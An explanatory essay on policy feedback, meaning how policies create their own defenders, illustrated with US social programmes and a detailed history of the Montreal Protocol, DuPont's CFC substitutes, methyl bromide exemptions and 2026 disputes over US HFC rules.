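# Policy feedback and defending constituencies: why some arms control, ozone and AI rules last

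## How a policy can create its own defenders

Policy feedback is the effect of an existing policy on later politics, including on the policy's own chances of survival. Political scientists developed the idea mostly by studying welfare states, where it helps explain why governments that wanted smaller public pensions or less public health insurance so often backed down. But it applies to any rule that shifts money, work or authority, including arms treaties and laws on artificial intelligence. Some of the people who gain from a rule may organise to keep it. They are its defending constituency if the rule created or increased their stake in it.

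A rule's legal status explains little about whether it lasts. Congress created Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, by ordinary statute in 1965, and it has outlasted presidents and Congresses of both parties. In 1988 Congress passed another ordinary statute for the same people, the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, which added prescription drug coverage. It passed overwhelmingly, with President Reagan's support. About a year later Congress repealed it, again by a large margin.

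In *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, Patashnik and Zelizer (2013) recount how President Johnson invited the leaders of the American Medical Association, the doctors' lobby, to what they thought was a press conference about Vietnam. When a reporter asked whether doctors would boycott Medicare, Johnson answered that it was the law of the land, turned to the senior doctor present and said, "Tell him." The doctor promised that the association would obey. Patashnik and Zelizer attribute Johnson's boldness to his confidence that the elderly would mobilise for their new benefits and that the public would turn on any profession that refused to treat them.

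### From Schattschneider to Pierson

The idea goes back to a 1935 book about tariffs, in which the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote that "new policies create a new politics". For about half a century, political scientists did little with this remark, treating policy as a result of politics and seldom as a cause. When that changed, researchers made many claims about policy's political effects before anyone organized them. Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, sorted these claims into a scheme that is still the usual starting point. It has two mechanisms, each of which can act on government officials, interest groups or the general public.

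A resource effect works through the money, jobs, authority or investments that a policy gives to some actors. Authority can matter as much as money. Sweden, for example, let trade unions administer unemployment funds, which gave workers a practical reason to join. Pierson cites research by Bo Rothstein finding that union membership rose fast and settled at a higher level in the countries that chose this design. In an older case, American Civil War veterans became a self-conscious lobby after Congress had already made their pensions more generous.

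An interpretive effect works through what people learn from a policy about their interests, their identity or the state. Pierson, drawing on Douglas Arnold, argues that ordinary voters respond only if the outcome is both visible and traceable. It is visible if people notice that something has happened to them. It is traceable if they can connect it to a government action, and that action to somebody they can reward or punish. Politicians know this, so they like to deliver benefits early through a short and obvious chain of causes, and burdens late through a long one.

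In Social Security, the American public pension, the two mechanisms work together. Each working generation pays, through a payroll tax, for the pensions of the generation before it. People who expect the pension save less or retire earlier, and by the time they are seventy they cannot undo those choices. If a government replaced the system with private savings, those already retired would still need their pensions, so current workers would have to finance their parents' retirement while saving for their own. Pierson calls this the double-payment problem and argues that it made any major privatisation impossible for Reagan.

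The comparison with Britain is what makes the argument more than a plausible story. Margaret Thatcher wanted much the same thing as Reagan and got a good deal of it. Conservative and Labour governments had kept replacing each other through the 1960s and 1970s, so Britain had never built a mature earnings-related pension, and far fewer people stood to pay twice. Two ideologically similar governments in the same decade met different inherited policies and got different results. (They also met different constitutions, and a British prime minister with a majority can do things that an American president cannot, so the comparison is good but not clean.)

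The interpretive side is simpler, because a pension directly affects how well an old person lives and it is easy to see who would be responsible for cutting it. Research by Andrea Campbell, which Patashnik and Zelizer summarise, found that Social Security helped make older Americans the most politically active age group in the country by giving them resources and more confidence that their participation counted. This left them better able to defend the programme they benefited from.

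The examples were persuasive, but Pierson admitted in the essay that nobody knew how common such effects were or when to expect them.

### Why ten firms organise before fifty million people

People with something to lose become a constituency only if they act together, and whether they do depends heavily on how the stake is divided among them. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why.

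Suppose a rule is worth $10 million a year to each of ten firms and $2 a year to each of 50 million people, so each group gains $100 million a year in total. If someone proposes repeal, a competent campaign to save the rule for another year costs $5 million and raises its chance of survival by 20 percentage points. The campaign's expected value to either group is $20 million, four times its cost, so both groups ought to pay for it.

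The campaign is worth 20 percent of $10 million, or $2 million, to a single firm, so no firm will pay the whole $5 million alone. But three firms can split the cost at about $1.7 million each and still come out ahead, even if the other seven contribute nothing. A group that small can easily reach an agreement.

The campaign is worth 40 cents to each person. If nobody gives more than that, it needs 12.5 million contributors, and mailing each of them a letter would cost more than the letter could raise. One person's 40 cents also doesn't change the result, so everyone has a reason to leave it to the others. Most people will never learn that they had two dollars at stake, whereas each of the ten firms probably employs somebody to read the regulations.

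Pierson notes that producers see a direct link between a tariff and their profits, while consumers who dislike a price rarely trace it to trade policy. Substitute producers, firms that sell the permitted replacement for something a regime restricts, can also see how the policy benefits them, which leaves them well placed to defend it. DuPont was in this position once governments restricted CFCs, the chemicals that thin the ozone layer.

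Large groups do sometimes organise, usually by offering members something that non-members cannot get. The American Association of Retired Persons (AARP), for example, sold "Medigap" insurance to cover what Medicare did not. People who joined for the insurance became part of a lobby for the elderly that Pierson describes as unmatched in other countries. A policy's design, including what it leaves out, can therefore help a group organise.

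The same reasoning applies to a policy's opponents. If a rule costs ten firms $10 million each and benefits 50 million people by a few dollars each, the firms can be expected to run a well-funded campaign for repeal, and the people who benefit to say almost nothing in the rule's defence.

### When the defenders fail to appear

Patashnik and Zelizer ask why policy feedback often fails to occur, and much of their answer concerns choices legislators make at the start, such as spreading benefits too thin. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s was meant to give intensive help to about a dozen distressed cities. To win votes, its sponsors widened it until 227 congressional districts were eligible, without increasing the total funding. No city received enough to care much about the programme, and within a few years the government folded it into another funding stream. Generous funding does not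 guarantee lasting support either. Congress cut back the 2022 US clean energy tax credits three years after passing them.

Social Security nearly failed because its benefits were delayed. The 1935 law began collecting payroll tax in 1937 but put off regular pensions until 1942, so for five years the programme would have had contributors and hardly any beneficiaries. A rival scheme, means-tested assistance for the elderly poor, paid out immediately and was more popular. In 1939 Congress brought the first pensions forward to 1940, made them more generous and extended coverage to surviving dependants, and in 1950 it raised benefits again. The programme needed both sets of changes to gain a dependable following, and it got them because its supporters still controlled Congress.

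Reformers may also leave in place institutions that their opponents can use to undo the reform. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many loopholes but left the rules for passing tax bills unchanged, and lobbyists used the same process to bring loopholes back. By contrast, when Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it set an end date for the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that had shielded the industry from competition. That left no obvious institution through which to restore the old rules. Some legislators have gone further and used policy to weaken their opponents. *Policy Feedback as Political Weapon* documents a network of American conservatives who promoted state laws against public sector unions. It finds that where those laws passed, union membership and revenue suffered large and lasting falls, and public employees became less politically active.

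Patashnik and Zelizer also cite evidence that the more legislators vote against a bill, the more likely a later Congress is to amend it. They suspect that a party-line vote is worse, because the losing party is a permanent organisation with good reason to keep opposing the law. Broad support at passage looks like the weakest of their conditions, though, since Congress passed the Catastrophic Coverage Act with broad support and later repealed it.

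Finally, the state may lack the capacity to carry out the policy or protect the people who depend on it. The most serious American case is Reconstruction, the attempt after the Civil War to secure the rights of freed slaves in the South. Black southerners won elections and built dense local organisations, forming about as strong a constituency as a policy can create. But they relied on unsympathetic federal courts and on an army that Congress was uneasy about using in peacetime. Once the troops left, white southerners took away their vote through violence and law, which Black southerners' organisation and motive could not prevent without a state willing to enforce the rules.

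### Feedback that weakens the policy

Policies can also produce self-undermining feedback, in which their costs or side effects strengthen their opponents or weaken their supporters. Jacobs and Weaver (2010), in *Policy Feedback and Policy Change*, argue that such effects are probably very common, although the literature has mostly covered self-reinforcing feedback. Patashnik's *Limiting Policy Backlash* adds that a policy can itself provoke a backlash, even if political conditions have not changed.

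A policy can lead those who lose from it to organise. In the early 1970s the US government passed a series of regulatory laws that applied across many industries, whereas older regulation had usually dealt with one industry at a time. Pierson quotes David Vogel's finding that this made executives in different businesses notice how much they had in common. They formed the Business Roundtable and revived the US Chamber of Commerce, creating a broader business lobby than the one that had failed to stop the laws.

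A policy can also lose the support of people it would benefit. The Catastrophic Coverage Act made the elderly pay for their own new benefits, partly through a higher general premium and partly through a surcharge that rose with income tax, up to $800 for the richest. Opponents told everyone over 65 that they would owe the full $800. This was false, but support collapsed, even among poorer pensioners who had the most to gain. People defend a policy based on what they believe they gain from it, so those who misunderstand a benefit won't defend it and may even oppose it.

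Support for a policy can also weaken slowly. Farmers, fuel producers and environmental groups all backed the European Union's promotion of biofuels at first. As the effects on land use and food prices became clearer, some of that coalition changed sides, and the EU reduced its support for biofuels without ending it. Feedback was both strengthening and weakening the policy, which is probably normal for a large policy. Jacobs and Mettler reach a similar view of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, in *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*. They argue that feedback does not always occur, and that partisanship and distrust of government can cancel it when it does. Galvin and Thurston argue in *The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback* that self-reinforcement is only one of many courses a policy might take.

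The field was slow to say this partly because of a flaw in method that Campbell pointed out, in a passage that Patashnik and Zelizer quote. Researchers had been selecting on the dependent variable, meaning they chose to study policies where feedback had visibly occurred. Books about Social Security and veterans' pensions can show how defenders arise, but not how often, because nobody wrote comparable books about programmes that gained no defenders.

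### How long policies last anyway

To judge whether defenders saved a policy, we need to know how often policies survive in general. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, followed US federal programmes after Congress created them and found that terminations and restructurings are common, although political scientists had long assumed that government programmes almost never end. Patashnik and Zelizer report that, according to this study, a spending programme has about a one percent chance of ending in each of its first ten years, and the risk slowly declines after that.

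At a termination rate of one percent a year, about 90 in a hundred new programmes still exist after ten years (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904). Berry and colleagues also found that Congress is most likely to end or cut a programme when its partisan make-up differs a lot from that of the Congress that created the programme. If a hostile majority doubled the yearly risk to two percent (an invented figure), about 82 in a hundred would survive the decade. Most programmes therefore outlast even an unfriendly Congress, although some survive with a much smaller budget, since appropriations also change a good deal.

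Evidence from close votes also poses a problem for the theory, and a bigger one. In *How long do policy changes matter*, the economist Freitas-Groff tracked more than 800 state policies that American voters had narrowly approved or rejected since 1900. Because the votes were so close, the two groups should be alike in most other respects, so the later difference between them measures the effect of passing. A century later, just under 80 percent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that narrowly failed (many of which passed at a later attempt). Yet Freitas-Groff found no evidence that the policies had created their own support or changed anybody's mind. The explanation that best fits the data is that people stop thinking about the question after the campaign, and the policy stays because nobody gets round to removing it.

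The study may be only limited evidence against the idea that policies create their own defenders. It is mainly about referendums in US states, and the influence of ten firms with a quiet lobbyist might not show up in such data. It also found less persistence where more people had reason to stay interested, and those are the policies for which defenders would matter most. But it does show that policies survive by default, so the fact that a rule has lasted twenty years is not by itself evidence that anyone is protecting it.

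### Five questions, and four other explanations

Five questions separate a working constituency from a policy that merely lasted.

1. Did the policy create the stake, or at least enlarge it? AARP shows how slippery this can be, because it was already selling health insurance to older people before Medicare existed. The policy gave it a better niche but did not invent it.
2. Are the holders of the stake organised? There should be an association, a budget, a legal team or something else that can act.
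3. Did they act when somebody threatened the policy? Lawsuits, testimony and lobbying records count. A statement of support in quiet times does not count for much.
4. Did their action change the outcome? This is the hardest to answer, since it requires some idea of what would have happened otherwise, and a comparison like Reagan and Thatcher is seldom available.
5. Did what they defended match the purpose of the regime, meaning the treaty or law together with its rules, agencies, funds and procedures? Civil War veterans defended their pensions very effectively. To middle-class reformers the pensions had become a scandal of political patronage, and Pierson, following Theda Skocpol, describes how that memory later held back federal social programmes for everybody else.

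A case can pass all five on a first reading and still have another explanation. Legal form is the obvious alternative, since a treaty with a slow exit procedure, or a statute that only a supermajority can amend, may last because it is difficult to remove. The two Medicare laws are a useful comparison because they had the same legal form but different fates. Having its own statute also didn't stop Congress from abolishing the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

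Support may also predate the policy. If the same groups wanted the rule just as much before it existed, the policy did not create their support. A change in their membership, money or position after it took effect would suggest that the policy had some influence. A rule may also last without defenders because it places little burden on anyone. Patashnik and Zelizer observe that Congress often passes symbolic laws that let members show support for a popular cause without imposing the burdens of real reform.

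The last alternative is that there was never a serious threat. Freitas-Groff's results suggest that this is the most common reason a policy survives, but it is also the hardest to distinguish from a constituency's success in defending the policy. A very strong constituency may deter attacks, and Pierson argues that lock-in appears as an absence of conflict, because the alternative has become unthinkable and no politician proposes it. An outside observer therefore can't tell from the lack of conflict whether people are afraid to touch a rule or have forgotten it. Sometimes there is evidence of deterrence, such as an opponent who drafted a repeal and dropped it after counting votes. Without such evidence, the case is undecided, and it would be a mistake to count it for either explanation.

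## The ozone treaty and the makers of CFC substitutes

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that hardly react with anything. They don't burn, aren't poisonous and used to be cheap, so manufacturers put them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and electronics firms cleaned circuit boards with them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them up and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom isn't used up when it destroys ozone, so a single one can destroy a large number of ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

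In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their output of CFCs, and within three years they had agreed to end it. DuPont, the world's largest producer, resisted regulation for about a decade, then began asking for stricter rules. Of all treaties, this one seems the most likely to have turned an industry into a defending constituency.

### DuPont changes sides

In the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997) describes how quickly the company lost the first fight over CFCs, which was about spray cans. In 1975 Johnson Wax said it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, other consumer brands followed, and by 1978 the US government had banned most such uses. Britain and France refused to do the same, so their producers, ICI and Atochem, went on selling CFCs for aerosols. Because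 of the ban, American producers lost an estimated fifth of the world market and were left with unused capacity, and the price of CFCs barely moved in real terms for more than ten years.

In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend the restrictions to other uses. DuPont helped organise producers and users to resist the plan through the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. The plan failed, though perhaps not because of the Alliance. Public interest had faded, new scientific reports had lowered the predicted ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent, and the incoming Reagan administration disliked regulation. DuPont then stopped funding its research on alternatives. Its chemists had identified several, but each was too toxic or too expensive, and no customer would pay more for a refrigerant while cheaper CFCs were legal.

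The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 revived the issue. In 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reran the models with realistic growth in production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, also concluded that strict American regulation was coming unless industry acted first. In September 1986 the Alliance endorsed international limits, and DuPont, which had waited for the Alliance to act, announced the same position. In March 1988 a NASA-led panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and in less than a week DuPont decided to stop making CFCs. By 1991 its executives were urging the head of the EPA to bring the deadline forward.

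DuPont's managers said that they had followed the science. One told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial side during the week of the 1988 decision. Maxwell and Briscoe consider this irrelevant because the company had settled on its commercial strategy two years earlier. In their account, DuPont wanted an international cap partly because the likely alternative was a stricter American law, which would again have shifted business to the Europeans, and partly because it expected to earn more from replacements than from CFCs. But CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, so the company could have risked that business either for profit or out of conscience.

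### What the treaty's terms were worth

*A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010) sets out the original terms of the Montreal Protocol. It covered five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals used to put out fires. Industrial countries had to freeze CFC production and consumption at the 1986 level, then cut them by 20 percent in 1993 and by a further 30 percent in 1998. Developing countries with low consumption got an extra ten years. The parties had to review the evidence at least every four years, and a qualified majority could then tighten the controls.

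Falling caps can raise a producer's profits by making its product scarce. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm makes 100 tonnes of a CFC for $900 a tonne and sells them for $1,000 a tonne, earning $10,000. A cap then cuts its output to 80 tonnes and the price rises to $1,400. The firm now earns $500 a tonne, or $40,000 in all. Without a legal cap, competitors would have supplied the missing 20 tonnes. Congress anticipated this gain, and by 1990 it had put a windfall tax on CFCs that took part of it. The tax hurt DuPont as a maker of CFCs, but it must also have helped DuPont sell replacements by making CFCs more expensive.

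Producers stood to gain more from the replacements. The best candidates were chemically similar to CFCs. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12 with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon, which does much less damage to ozone. Replacing both gives a hydrofluorocarbon, or HFC, which does none. Making the new chemicals took difficult chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars in new factories, so only a few large companies could compete. Maxwell and Briscoe report that producers expected to sell them at five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs. At that price, nobody would buy them unless governments took CFCs off the market.

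The customers who would pay for the switch to CFC substitutes had little reason to fight it. Refrigerant is a tiny part of the cost of a refrigerator, so even a large rise in its price adds little to what the customer pays. As with a tariff, a few producers had far more at stake than any one buyer.

Trade bans protected the new market from competition by producers in non-member countries. One year after the treaty took effect, members could no longer import the controlled chemicals from non-members. About four years after it took effect, the ban extended to products containing those chemicals. Producers in a country that stayed out therefore could not undercut producers inside, and the country risked losing its export markets. Gareau notes that many observers regard these bans as the treaty's main means of enforcement. The bans also mattered to DuPont, whose support depended on assurances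 from American officials that the terms would give European producers no advantage.

### Did the profit come before the treaty?

Support that predates a policy is not feedback from it, so the order of events matters. DuPont may have backed the treaty because it already expected to profit from regulation, or it may have invested in substitutes because of the treaty and then pressed for tighter rules to protect that investment. In either case, DuPont in 1990 would have had new chemicals to sell and a strong preference for banning the old ones, so its position that year doesn't show which explanation is right.

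Maxwell and Briscoe's evidence favours the first account. DuPont knew of promising chemicals by the late 1970s and understood in 1986 that a worldwide cap would improve their commercial prospects. Its search for substitutes had cost about $70 million between 1975 and 1980, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, and it revived the programme in 1986, a year before governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Journalists and some scholars later went further, saying the substitutes had been ready all along.

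Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested that claim by counting. The study takes 14 molecules that experts of the time considered the best candidates to replace CFCs and searches for their names in US patents and in scientific articles. A rise after 1987 would prove little by itself, since chemists may have been publishing more about everything. So Dugoua also tracked a set of hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have similar industrial uses but nothing to do with ozone, and kept the 28 whose earlier trends came closest to those of the substitutes. The estimate is a difference between two differences:

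effect = (substitutes after − substitutes before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Before the treaty, the average CFC substitute appeared in about 5.4 new patents a year. From 1988 to 1992, it appeared in about 21 more a year than expected from the comparison group, an increase of almost 400 percent. The increase for scientific articles was more than 500 percent.

These figures probably overstate the increase in chemists' work, because many patents name several of the molecules and the method counts such a patent once for each. Dugoua's second method treats all 14 molecules as a single unit, counts every document once, and compares the total with a weighted average of other pollutants that had matched it before the treaty. On this method, patents rose by 135 percent and articles by about 180 percent, with the increase still beginning after 1987.

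Monthly patent filings climbed gradually after the treaty. If firms had made their discoveries earlier and kept them secret until a treaty made them worth patenting, they would have rushed to file in the first months, before a competitor did. DuPont and its rival Allied did file a few patents within weeks that other inventors went on to cite heavily, so they evidently had some discoveries ready, but most of their patents came after 1989. Dugoua also points out that chemists had known some of these molecules since the 1930s, but lacked knowledge of their toxicity, a cheap way to produce them in bulk, and equipment that would run on them.

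The comparison pollutants control for general trends in chemistry but not for news about ozone, and in March 1988, six months after the signing, scientists firmly tied the ozone hole to CFCs. To check whether public alarm was behind the surge, Dugoua looks at six substitutes with purely industrial uses and finds that patents on almost all of them also rose sharply, which makes consumer pressure an unlikely explanation. But a manager who read the 1988 findings might have expected tough regulation even without the Montreal Protocol. The estimate also covers everything that followed the treaty, including its amendments and the national laws that carried it out, so it measures the effect of the whole regime rather than the 1987 text alone.

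Both accounts can be right, because they concern different things. In 1986 DuPont had an expectation of profit, and it could drop an expectation at no cost, as it had dropped its research programme when the threat of regulation receded in the early 1980s. A few years later it had patents and factories that would lose much of their value if CFCs came back. The treaty did not create DuPont's interest in regulation, but it made that interest much larger and much harder to abandon. It also brought in new people. Of the 566 firms that patented on substitutes after 1987, 87 percent had never done so before, and these newcomers filed 43 percent of the patents. (Some of them were drug companies looking for a new propellant for asthma inhalers, so not every one was a future substitute producer.)

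Maxwell and Briscoe's account also includes an earlier case of policy feedback. CFCs were a poor business for DuPont by 1986, largely because the American aerosol ban had left the industry with too much capacity. ICI and Atochem had kept their aerosol customers, and Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. Similar firms that had operated under different policies took different sides. The comparison isn't perfect, because DuPont's chairman in the 1970s, Irving Shapiro, believed in working with regulators, and the company continued to do so after he left.

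Dugoua uses the findings to answer a discouraging result in economics. Scott Barrett showed in 1994 that countries will join a large environmental treaty only if the cuts are cheap, in which case they would have made most of them anyway. His model holds the cost of cutting constant. If the cost instead falls as firms gain experience, a modest treaty can lead to a stricter one. In an invented example, a country values a 50 percent cut in CFCs at 4 and a complete phase-out at 8, but the cut would cost 3 and the phase-out 12. It agrees to the cut. Its firms then learn to do without CFCs, the cost of a phase-out falls to 6, and the country agrees to that too at the next meeting. The ozone treaty followed roughly this course. In London in 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

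### Businesses on different sides

Falkner's history of those later meetings shows that "industry" was not a single constituency. The CFC users mostly stayed out of the argument until after Montreal, and then responded in different ways.

European makers of spray cans first expected to switch to HCFC-22. Then Johnson Wax and others began to advertise products as "ozone friendly", and rivals felt they could no longer defend a chemical that still harmed ozone a little. The whole sector moved to hydrocarbons, which turned out to be cheaper. Electronics firms had insisted that they could not clean circuit boards without CFC-113, but within a few years they had found other cleaners or redesigned the process so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. In both sectors, the chemical companies lost customers they had hoped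 would buy a substitute. But governments saw from these changes that a phase-out was possible, which made it easier for them to agree to one.

Refrigerator manufacturers, by contrast, worked closely with the chemical companies and waited for them to supply a substitute for CFCs. When Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German firm to build refrigerators cooled by hydrocarbons, the large German manufacturers campaigned against the idea before copying it. By 1996 the technology had 90 percent of the German household market, at the expense of the HFCs sold by the chemical company Hoechst. Safety rules kept it out of the United States. Producers of substitutes defend the market for their own product, and they can lose that market to a better product even if the treaty succeeds.

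The producers were also divided. DuPont broke with the others in March 1988, and in 1989 Hoechst went further, announcing that it would stop making CFCs by 1995. Germany then pressed the rest of the European Community for an early date. At the London meeting the Europeans argued for 1997, while the Americans, whose largest producer doubted it could meet that date, held out for 2000. Falkner thinks DuPont's 1988 announcement did more than the science to change what negotiators considered possible, since the NASA findings did not require any particular policy and most users still wanted to leave the treaty as it was. This may be so, but the announcement came within days of the findings, so nobody can observe how governments would have reacted to the findings alone.

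There is stronger evidence that producers helped to tighten the treaty than that they saved it from repeal. The US came closest to repeal in the mid-1990s, when members of Congress held hearings against what they called alarmist ozone science and introduced bills to weaken or abolish the controls. Most of this backlash had faded by 1996. American producers had by then invested in substitutes and had little to gain from going back, but Gareau's account of the episode does not credit them with defeating the bills. Earlier, in 1993, carmakers warned that 140 million American cars still needed CFCs for air conditioning. Even the US government, which had been pushing for a faster end to production, asked DuPont to keep making CFCs for another year.

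### Money, offices and experts

In 1990 developing countries objected to paying to fix the problem, because industrial countries used more than 80 percent of the CFCs. At their London meeting that year, the parties responded by creating the Multilateral Fund, which covers developing countries' costs of switching and which the parties refill every three years. The fund is a clear example of a resource effect, and it also gives the recipients a regular occasion to act together.

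Their most recent chance came at a meeting in Kigali in November 2026. In July, the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, had reported that the treaty's technical panel estimated the need for 2027–2029 at $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion. The parties settled on $695 million, a little over half the panel's lower figure and 28 percent less than the record $965 million that Climate Citizen's *Montreal Protocol continues to deliver on ozone reduction and climate* (2024) gives for the previous three years. Only $360 million is new money, and the other $335 million is left over from earlier rounds. The Ozone Secretariat calls the package adequate, but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates disagreed. The large unspent balance gave donors a reasonable argument for paying less, but the result also shows the limits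 of this constituency, since recipients can object to the sum but cannot make donors pay more.

The Fund also pays for national ozone offices in developing-country governments, which license imports of controlled chemicals, report national figures and prepare projects. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that the Fund has approved first-stage plans for reducing HFCs in 91 countries, worth $174.5 million, and is helping 127 countries to draw up inventories of used and unwanted chemicals. Officials in the ozone offices owe this work to the treaty, so they have strong reason to want it to continue. No government has left the treaty, so it is hard to know whether these officials have ever kept a reluctant one in it.

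The technical panels are a third group, and probably a more influential one. The parties needed people who could judge whether a factory could do without a given chemical, and most of those people worked in industry. Gareau explains that CFC producers could not sit on the overseeing panel but could join the committees under it that examined particular uses. In 1989 the panel reported that the world could cut the five CFCs by more than 95 percent by 2000, and in 1991 that it could eliminate almost all of them between 1995 and 1997. Each time, the parties tightened the schedule at their next major meeting. Falkner stresses that the members had to act as technical experts and could only advise. But they largely decided what counted as feasible, and governments seldom went beyond it.

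The halons show that a phase-out can succeed without the backing of companies that profit from substitutes, if it demands little of users. The committee on halons could not at first agree that a full phase-out was possible, because the available alternatives were imperfect. Yet industrial countries stopped producing halons before CFCs, and well before chemical replacements were fully on the market. Users had been releasing most of the halon in tests and leaks, and existing stocks were large enough to last them for years. Some users still rely on those stocks. Aircraft still carried halon 1301 for fighting fires in late 2025 because nobody had found an effective alternative, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

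### Strawberries

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers use to sterilise soil before planting, and its bromine destroys ozone more efficiently than chlorine does. In 1991 the United States used about 25,000 tonnes of it, almost 40 percent of the world total, and about half of that went to growing Florida tomatoes and California strawberries. When the parties took it up in 1992, it looked like the easiest large gain still available, because they had the same treaty, trade bans and kind of expert committee that had just dealt with CFCs.

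Unlike the makers of CFCs, the producers of methyl bromide had no substitutes to sell. Growers had other ways to treat soil, but they feared higher costs and competition from Chinese strawberries. Producers sat on the expert committee from the start, and Gareau describes years of accusations of bad faith. In 1998 the committee concluded that alternatives existed for 95 percent of uses, but its members remained divided over strawberries.

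The parties set a 2005 deadline for industrial countries to stop using methyl bromide, but they wrote an exemption that was much easier to obtain than the one for CFCs. To keep using a CFC, a country had to show that the use was critical for health, safety or the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, its government only had to find that going without would cause a "significant market disruption". The United States based its case on economic studies that the California Strawberry Commission had helped to fund. When the parties resisted in 2003, the American delegate warned that a refusal "could shatter the fragile coalition within the United States" that supported such treaties. Gareau reads this as a threat to withdraw, although the quoted words don't mention withdrawal. The parties eventually allowed almost 10,000 tonnes for American strawberries and tomatoes in 2005, the deadline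 year. By 2009 the United States held more than 90 percent of the world's exemptions.

The contrast between methyl bromide and CFCs is the best evidence that commercial stakes mattered, because it rules out legal form as the explanation. The comparison is imperfect, since in the same period scientists cut their estimate of methyl bromide's power to destroy ozone from 0.7 to 0.4, on a scale where the most common CFCs score about 1, which slightly weakened the case for haste. The growers' success was also only partial. American exemptions had fallen to a little over 5,000 tonnes by 2007, about a fifth of what the country used in 1991. The treaty still reduced methyl bromide without the support of a substitute producer, but more slowly and on terms that the growers had largely shaped.

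### The substitute becomes the next problem

HCFCs still contain chlorine, but the ones producers proposed as replacements do 2 to 10 percent as much damage to ozone as CFCs. Negotiators in 1987 left HCFCs out of the treaty so that industry would have something to switch to. DuPont planned to use them to meet up to 40 percent of future CFC demand. Scientists were warning by 1988 that HCFC-22 might soon become unacceptable, but chemical companies expanded production anyway.

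When environmental groups asked for limits on HCFCs, DuPont made much the same arguments it had made for CFCs. Its representative told Congress in 1990 to be sceptical of claims that other technologies were ready. Its new argument was harder to dismiss: if governments threatened to ban the replacement, nobody would invest in it, and users would stay with the far more harmful CFCs. Congress restricted HCFCs anyway. The producers did better internationally. The London meeting agreed only on a voluntary end to HCFCs by 2040, or by 2020 if possible. At Copenhagen in 1992 the producers could no longer prevent a formal phase-out, but the American delegation, supported by France, kept HCFCs legal for air conditioning in large buildings until 2030. The two countries were home to the leading HCFC producers, DuPont and Elf Atochem. In Vienna in 1995 the technical panel advised that ending HCFCs by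 2015 was feasible but would force owners to scrap equipment that still had years of use left. The parties chose 2020 and let suppliers service existing machines for another ten years.

By then the pressure for an earlier date came mostly from Europe, which had been the reluctant side in the 1980s. Falkner traces part of the reversal to ICI. The British company had invested in HFCs and decided against building new HCFC plants, so it told its customers and its government that a quick move past HCFCs was possible and desirable. DuPont had invested in both and wanted time to earn back what it had spent on HCFCs. Developing countries, which started later, are still phasing HCFCs out with the Fund's help, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 13 July 2026* (2026). The Kigali Amendment of 2016 brought HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate,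 under the treaty as well.

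## The 2026 lawsuits over weakened US refrigerant rules

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the substitutes that do not deplete the ozone layer, are powerful greenhouse gases. A gas's global warming potential (GWP) is the heat that a given weight of it traps, usually over a century, compared with the same weight of carbon dioxide. HFCs have GWPs ranging from hundreds into the thousands. Unchecked HFC emissions could warm the planet by up to 0.5 degrees Celsius by 2100, according to the Massachusetts Office of the Attorney General's *AG Campbell Challenges Trump Administration Rule That Weakens Regulation* (2026).

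In 2016, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed at Kigali to reduce HFCs in steps, as they had done with CFCs. Congress wrote similar cuts into the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which President Trump signed in December 2020. In May 2026, his second administration relaxed some of the limits that the EPA had set under the Act. Within five weeks, trade associations of American companies that make, distribute and install refrigeration equipment sued to restore the stricter limits.

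### Why manufacturers lobbied for limits on HFCs

By 2016 American chemical companies had developed hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which don't damage ozone and trap little heat. Like DuPont's CFC substitutes, HFOs would sell poorly while the old refrigerants were cheap and legal. HARDI and PHCC, which represent American refrigeration wholesalers and plumbing and cooling contractors, write in their *Brief of Amici Curiae Heating, Air-Conditioning & Refrigeration Distributors International* (2026) that the industry supported both Kigali and the AIM Act. They also say that companies have since spent billions of dollars on the change, and that without the phase-down foreign makers of older refrigerants and equipment would flood the market.

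How the EPA divides the permitted supply also suits established firms. It gives each producer and importer tradable allowances based on past market share, a method the industry backed for CFCs in 1988. A newcomer can't take much of the market by selling HFCs more cheaply, and many allowance holders also make the refrigerants that are replacing HFCs.

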